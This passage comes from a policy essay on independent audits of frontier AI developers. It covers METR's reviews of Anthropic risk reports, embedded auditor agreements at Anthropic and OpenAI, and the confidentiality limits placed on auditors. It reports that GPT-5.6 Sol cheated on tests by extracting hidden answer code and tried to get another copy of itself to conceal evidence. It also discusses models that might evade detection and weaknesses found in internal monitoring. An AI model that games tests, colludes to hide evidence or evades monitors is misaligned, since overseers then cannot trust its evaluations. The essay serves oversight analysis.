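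The point about checking products also applies to DVD. A parent who wanted to know whether a disc's parental controls followed the rules needed Part 3 of the specification, just as a parent might need the toy standard to check a toy. But the judgment would not have given the parent access to the Format Book, because no EU law presumed that a disc was lawful if it followed the book. The judgment also doesn't give access to an AI developer's training records, which describe how a company made a particular product rather than what a product should be like. It gives people a right to read standards such as the toy standard, but they may still lack the information they need to check whether a product meets them.

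National bodies still sell standards after the ruling, but people can now ask the European Commission for copies under its rules on access to documents. Many European standards are based on international ones from ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission. In December 2024 the two organizations went to the General Court to challenge the European Commission's release of standards derived from their work. The dispute could affect AI too, since European committees also draw on international AI standards.

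This problem is less urgent for auditors of frontier models. The standards being developed mainly concern high-risk systems, and the rules for those systems will not apply until December 2027 at the earliest. The Code of Practice serves a similar purpose for frontier models, and anyone can download it for free. Buyers of European standards also do not normally have to agree to keep the contents secret, so an auditor who buys one can report which requirement a product failed.

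### Whether researchers can test without permission

Researchers who cannot get access from a developer or a regulator can still test a model as ordinary customers. In the United States, some worried that bypassing a model's safeguards might violate section 1201, the law that the film studios used against DeCSS. They asked the Copyright Office for an exemption to study bias and other harmful behaviour in generative AI. The Office considers such requests every three years.

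In October 2024 the Librarian of Congress, acting on the Copyright Office's advice, rejected the proposal. The Office recognised that the research was important but concluded that section 1201 was not the main obstacle. The problems researchers described came mostly from developers' control over their own services. A developer can suspend a researcher's account or limit how many questions the researcher can send, and a copyright exemption would not prevent either. The Office suggested that Congress or other agencies were better placed to act.

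This reasoning is sound but incomplete. An existing exemption allows good-faith security research on software, but only if the researcher lawfully acquired the device it runs on or has permission from the computer's owner. Someone who buys a DVD player can meet the first condition, but a closed AI model runs on the developer's computers, so researchers studying it generally need the developer's permission.

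Signatories to the EU's Code of Practice promise not to punish evaluators by legal or technical means, which deals with the obstacle that the Copyright Office identified. But the promise protects only evaluators whom a signatory has selected and who follow its rules, so a researcher who tests a model without an invitation can still lose their account.

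## 2025 to 2026: Auditors admitted under confidentiality terms

In 2025 and 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI let a few invited auditors see far more than any customer could, under contracts that limited what the auditors could publish. Most of the public record comes from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests frontier models and reviews developers' safety claims.

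### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

In its risk reports, Anthropic argues that its models pose little risk of some kind of serious harm and sets out its evidence. METR published its first review of one of these reports in October 2025. For that review, METR received non-public evidence through existing internal documents, written answers to its questions, and interviews with key employees. It tried to mark where this evidence had influenced its conclusions, so readers could see which parts they had to take on trust.

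The next review, in March 2026, concerned Anthropic's report on whether the model Claude Opus 4.6 might commit sabotage. METR (2026) worked from an unredacted copy, reviewed both Anthropic's argument and the redactions in the public version, and found that the report generally presented its evidence clearly. That month METR also published the results of a test, listed in its *Updates*, in which one of its staff spent three weeks looking for weaknesses in the systems Anthropic uses to monitor AI agents inside the company and found several.

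The third review was much more critical. In February 2026 Anthropic had argued that Opus 4.6 could not easily do the job of an entry-level researcher at the company, and that the risk of it automating research was therefore very low. METR explained that Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff, because models already scored too well on most of its autonomy tests for the results to be informative.

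In May, METR (2026) found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR said that sixteen people were too few and that the questions were too coarse and poorly framed. Its earlier research had also shown that people find it hard to give well-calibrated answers to surveys like this. METR added that Anthropic's argument did not account for the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before it could do all of it.

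Most of this criticism required only the survey's questions and the number of people who answered. Rivals could hardly have used that information to build a better model, so the review supports publishing such details more than it supports reserving them for auditors.

For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, four companies each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw chains of thought. They also shared non-public information about how they used and monitored AI internally and how quickly their models were improving. METR wrote a private report for each company, then a public report on all four after the companies approved which non-public information it could disclose.

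METR designed this exercise to be repeated periodically and assessed companies rather than individual models. This approach suits an industry whose products change constantly, and it covers models that a company uses internally but has not released. However, the companies could keep non-public evidence from everyone except METR, whereas a DVD manufacturer could not stop a laboratory from telling Toshiba that a player had failed.

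### Why deeper access to GPT-5.6 Sol did not give a firm measurement

In June 2026 METR published its pre-release evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. According to METR, OpenAI provided the final model, a "railfree" version, the raw chain of thought, and a guide to setting up the software that runs the model as a coding agent. OpenAI also updated its answers to a questionnaire from the Frontier Risk Report. This was much more than an ordinary customer gets.

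METR wanted to estimate the model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person takes to do the tasks that the model completes about half the time. But the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR counted the attempts in which the model cheated.

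| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can reliably measure |

The upper end of the middle range, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work. METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. Excluding the cheating attempts removed all the data for several of the longest and most informative tasks.

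The problem was in the test, so more access to the model would not have fixed it. METR needed long tasks that the model could not pass by exploiting a fault in the test environment. A DVD laboratory had an easier job, because a player cannot recognize the reference disc and behave differently when it is inserted.

METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond other leading models in software and research, and that it would not make fully automated AI research possible. Because its own test had failed, METR had to base these conclusions on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared.

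METR was also somewhat reassured by how openly the model misbehaved. OpenAI had noticed the misconduct and told METR about it, which suggested that OpenAI would notice worse misconduct. But the reported incidents included attempts to get another copy of the model to conceal evidence. If a later model appeared to behave better, METR would not know whether the model had improved or had become better at avoiding detection. METR wrote that testing before release cannot settle this, because doing so requires deep access to a developer's internal systems.

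METR had signed a standard NDA, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve its post. The two sides had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check only for confidential information, and METR reported that it changed no conclusions because of the review. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that depended on non-public information. METR therefore warned readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight", though it defended NDAs as a useful way for developers to share technical details.

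Anthropic's terms were similar at the time. When METR (2026) assessed Claude Mythos 5.1 in September, it worked under an unpaid agreement that let Anthropic review and edit the summary before METR signed off on the final text. Anthropic supplied scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. METR also had ten business days to run a few tests of its own, half the minimum that the EU's Code of Practice suggests for most tests.

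### The promise of employee-like access

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling on AI companies to slow down and admit embedded auditors, who work inside a developer with access to its systems and staff. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that Amodei named METR as a suitable choice. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he also supported independent evaluators with employee-like access.

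Anthropic also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary pledge by AI companies. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes it as a promise to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators. A company could keep that promise while showing its auditors very little, so the essay committed Anthropic to more than the Accord did.

Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on 15 October. Six METR employees received company equipment, a workspace and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic could require them to redact certain sensitive findings but could not veto their reports, as Boero (2026) also reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. Anthropic was also working with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and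 the consulting firm Accenture. Evaluators other than METR get less access and more limited rights to publish.

Anthropic gave two reasons for not publishing everything. Some of the information could help malicious actors, and some was commercially sensitive, such as details of computing power and training. Evaluators would instead see this information in private and share "evidence and reasoned conclusions" with the public. Anthropic also set conditions for choosing evaluators, including that they should understand how tests of advanced models go wrong and should not own shares in the company they evaluate.

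The change in terms is easiest to see in METR's own statements about what each developer could do to its text.

| METR's publication | Developer | Developer's power over the text |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | OpenAI | Approval required |
| Claude Mythos 5.1, 1 September 2026 | Anthropic | Could review and edit |
| Misalignment section of a risk report, 20 October 2026 | Anthropic | Could veto publication or redact anything |
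| Pace of AI research, 5 November 2026 | Anthropic | Could redact non-public information, but METR could disclose that it had |

METR had agreed to the review of 20 October before Anthropic announced the new terms. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) states that Anthropic did not use its right to redact and that METR did not change any conclusion. The reviewers had seen only Anthropic's internal version of the report, and they called their work "relatively lightweight". The redactions came in November, under the better terms, because by then METR had seen far more that Anthropic wanted to protect.

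### What METR set out to learn in November

METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They wanted to know whether the company's models were improving faster than before and, if so, how much of the acceleration was due to AI. The second question matters because AI that speeds up AI research could produce better AI, which would speed up the research again, and safety work might not keep pace.

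An outsider could have roughly estimated the first answer from released models. The second depends on how researchers inside the company spend their time, what computing power they have and which of their ideas work. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) lists the evidence METR used: internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI usage, and about fifteen staff interviews. The team's work equaled about two and a half people working full-time, or very roughly 1,100 hours. The blue team in the sandbagging experiment had 240 hours for five models.

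METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. The estimate applied to "well-specified" tasks, such as programming problems that a computer can mark. METR was very uncertain about it and would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

The estimate came mainly from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks into a single scale. Since October 2025, index scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9.

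When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's older scores might have been too low, which would make the recent rise look steeper than it was, or that Anthropic might tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. Which explanation is correct affects how much of the doubling is real. The benchmarks were also becoming less informative as models approached the maximum score.

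METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for most of the acceleration, perhaps about 80%, though other factors had probably contributed in late 2025. Chan and Huamani report that METR's team had some internal disagreements and found no shortage of computing power or data holding Anthropic back. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, but Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life" suggesting it might soon.

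### What Anthropic removed

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states at the top that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could include this statement because it had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. Anthropic said its aim was to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could freely publish its highest-level conclusions about risk.

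METR included a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. According to Bot Mutiny, the items METR had seen but could not describe included key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress (improvement from better methods rather than more computing power), and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to hide.

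Anthropic's reason is serious, because details that helped rivals progress faster would undermine Amodei's call to slow down. METR is also vulnerable to leaks. In August it reported that attackers had stolen one of its keys for using public models and had later probed its publicly accessible systems, although it believed they had reached nothing sensitive.

But the redactions also removed the evidence readers most needed to judge the result. METR wrote that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's own researchers were unsure how to put it together. Given that ambiguity, another expert might reasonably have reached a different conclusion, and METR acknowledged that the public had to rely on its judgment more than would be ideal.

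Other experts could not repeat the analysis either. According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman, who leads policy at Hugging Face, said that repeatable tests and evaluators' expertise matter alongside access. A second auditor with the same access could have independently checked the analysis without anything being published, much as Gregor Leander's study of the TETRA cipher TEA3 gave users a second opinion.

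Anthropic also changed the scope midway through. METR had planned to check how the company divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer, but Anthropic dropped the check before METR had reached a conclusion. METR could tell the public about the change, but nobody outside the company learned how the computing power was divided.

### What METR could still reveal

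METR published a second document on the same day, a *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July had been low, but thought the models might plausibly have already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

METR had read both versions of the August risk report, so it could compare Anthropic's public claims with its internal ones. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor ...". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate there was just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it also said "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

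METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Chan and Huamani quote METR's judgment that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

Anthropic's public statement was not false, and the numerical difference is small. But someone who read only the public report could not have known that the company considered the opposite plausible. METR learned this through contextual access, and its contract let it tell the public, whereas a DVD laboratory could not have told buyers a similarly awkward fact about a manufacturer's player.

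### What OpenAI agreed with four organisations

OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November 2026 in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The four participants were Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. All four test AI models or study how they work, but each was to examine something different. The table draws on Transluce's account and on OpenAI's terms as quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

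| Organisation | Subject | Access |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Selected models and training checkpoints, relevant training data, test results, monitoring records and researchers |
| Goodfire | Monitoring and debugging of training runs | Models' internal activity, analysed with Goodfire's own platform |
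| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | Samples of checkpoints, training and test transcripts, and monitoring records from that run |
| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's alignment tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking | A handful of models with raw chains of thought, selected tests, transcripts and safety documents |

Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding successful results, and a checkpoint is a copy of the model saved partway through training. With several checkpoints, an auditor can see when a bad behavior first appeared. The experiments with planted flaws suggest that auditors need these forms of access, which go well beyond the terms of METR's evaluation in June.

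The time available to auditors varies. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot starting in early December, with a fuller assessment intended for early 2027. OpenAI and METR also reached a preliminary agreement on a second assessment, of the systems that monitor OpenAI's models.

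One employee of METR and one of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had already spent three weeks testing OpenAI's monitoring of its internal AI agents and found several weaknesses. According to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI said it had fixed those that affected systems in use, but METR had not verified this. A repeat assessment could verify the fixes if its scope includes them.

### What the four can publish

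All four can publish, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay. Apollo Research has explained its terms in posts that Mowshowitz quotes. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because the finding is unfavourable. Under what it calls "meta-transparency" rights, Apollo Research can explain how any redaction affects its conclusions and the reader's ability to judge them.

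Under one restriction, Apollo Research cannot publish what an OpenAI employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo Research can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that the company ran a safety test five times and reported the best result. Apollo Research would have to find the other four results or ask OpenAI to confirm the story. If OpenAI refused, Apollo Research could report the refusal and how it limited the conclusions, but not what the engineer had said.

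Interviews are most valuable for learning things that nobody wrote down, and this rule makes those things the hardest to report. There is still a fair argument for it, since an employee may be wrong or know only part of the story, and a company should not have to answer for every casual remark.

Transluce accepted a different limit. It will examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it cannot publish any results about such models, even if it finds a dangerous fault. The complete findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which could act on them.

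The same committee is the last step in resolving disputes. Transluce takes a disagreement about access or redactions first to its contact at OpenAI, then to executives and the committee, though it can also go to the committee directly. Transluce calls the committee independent, but it is part of the organisation being assessed. The EU's AI Office would be a more neutral judge.

Transluce can request more access as it works, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it requested, what OpenAI approved or refused, and how those decisions affected Transluce's conclusions. This safeguard takes little effort and is useful because a company that refuses a reasonable request must expect readers to learn of it. DVD licensees had no comparable right to describe what the laboratories had declined to tell them.

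The arrangements also address conflicts of interest. OpenAI's protocols include disclosure of conflicts and cooling-off periods, and Transluce says that OpenAI must approve each embedded employee. One member of METR's team for its assessment at Anthropic had been offered a job there and declined it. METR disclosed this and asked a colleague who had no such conflict to review that person's work. Screening by the developer is a poor remedy on its own, because the developer could also use it to keep out an auditor it finds difficult.

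### Whether OpenAI kept its promise

Altman had spoken of employee-like access in September, but Transluce wrote that its own access was not comparable. Many AI safety researchers thought the programme fell far short of what the company had promised, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). On the day of the announcement, Altman told a conference that an outside opinion on safety work would become "increasingly important and valuable".

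Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, welcomed the choice of assessors and pointed out that nobody had forced OpenAI to admit them. Mowshowitz thought it plausible that the programme met OpenAI's commitments under the White House Accord, as the company said, but judged that it did not meet Altman's pledge, which OpenAI's announcement did not mention. Both judgments are reasonable, because OpenAI committed to much less under the Accord than Altman pledged.

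In early December, Alex Meinke, Apollo Research's head of research, complained publicly that OpenAI was treating "one part of one model's training" as everything Apollo could assess. OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*). Outside researchers said the limits could prevent Apollo from reaching a definitive finding (EconoTimes, 2026, *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot*).

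Apollo Research's complaint is understandable given the announced plan, which was to assess four claims: that training had not rewarded models for subverting their developers' control, that strong tests did not provoke subversion, that models had not attempted it during internal use, and that their reasoning would reveal it. Records from one part of one model's training could help with the first claim but could hardly settle the third, because it concerns what models did after training.

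OpenAI could reply that it had offered access only to "selected" models and checkpoints, and that the first stage was always going to be narrower than the whole assessment. The published terms do not settle the matter because they do not specify how much "selected" has to include. Future Media's licence with Toshiba at least named the books and product categories it covered. An audit contract could similarly list the models, training stages and records the auditor will see, and require the developer to explain publicly any later cuts to that list.

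### Who pays the auditors

Unlike the DVD laboratories, METR takes no payment from the companies whose products it checks and relies on donations, according to Chan and Huamani. In August 2026, METR reported that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months. Transluce is not accepting payment from OpenAI for its pilot either, although OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides devices and a workspace.

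The companies give METR free tokens, the units of text by which developers measure and charge for the use of their models. METR says it uses them for evaluations, research and engineering. In the November assessment, it used Anthropic's tokens mostly to analyse data. Some free use is hard to object to because an auditor needs to use the model it is auditing, but free use for unrelated research is closer to a gift.

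The financial position of the other two organisations is less clear. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, who will use them to improve their models, although Goodfire will also publish some of them. Mowshowitz thought this looked a lot like contract work, and cited a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had turned it down. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence. But the term "assessor" is used both for helping a developer to debug its training and for checking the developer's claims, which are different jobs.

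### Whether METR is independent enough

Four days after Amodei's essay, Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors regulators place in banks, and Gyges objected that those supervisors work for the government and have legal powers over the bank.

Gyges complained mainly about personal ties. METR had disclosed that some of its staff had strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it worked in a research centre that also hosted some of those employees. Gyges argued that an accountant with such ties to a client would probably have to withdraw from the audit, and suggested that METR hire an accounting firm to review its conflicts of interest publicly. That would be a reasonable step whether or not the accusation is fair.

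Gyges also argued that tokens worth millions of dollars are a form of payment even if METR never sells them. METR's recent funding included $10 million from a programme at the research organisation RAND. The programme had received its money from Coefficient Giving, whose main donors have invested in Anthropic. Gyges suspected that the money had been meant for METR from the start but acknowledged having no proof. Anthropic's connection to this funding is indirect, and donors who own part of a company do not necessarily want its auditors to be lenient, but the connection might still be a problem under the rules for statutory auditors.

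Gyges also thought METR was too small, with about 35 employees against Anthropic's thousands. The November assessment is partial evidence against this, since a team equal to two and a half people found a discrepancy between Anthropic's public and private reports and produced a detailed estimate of the company's progress. But that team was studying one question and could not have followed everything Anthropic was doing, which is what resident supervisors try to do at a bank.

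METR's publications are the best evidence against the charge that it is too close to Anthropic to criticise it. In May METR rejected the reasoning behind one of the company's risk reports. In November it drew attention to the redactions in another and said that the report understated the pace of progress. A captured auditor would be unlikely to publish such criticism, but this does not prove that METR would publish something far more damaging, such as a finding that Anthropic should not release a model on which its revenue depended.

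Gyges's last objection is harder to answer. Anthropic invited METR and could ask it to leave, so METR has a reason to stay on good terms with the company. METR acknowledged in its November report that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies. The European Commission could remove this pressure by appointing METR or another auditor under Article 92 of the AI Act, which gives the developer no veto.
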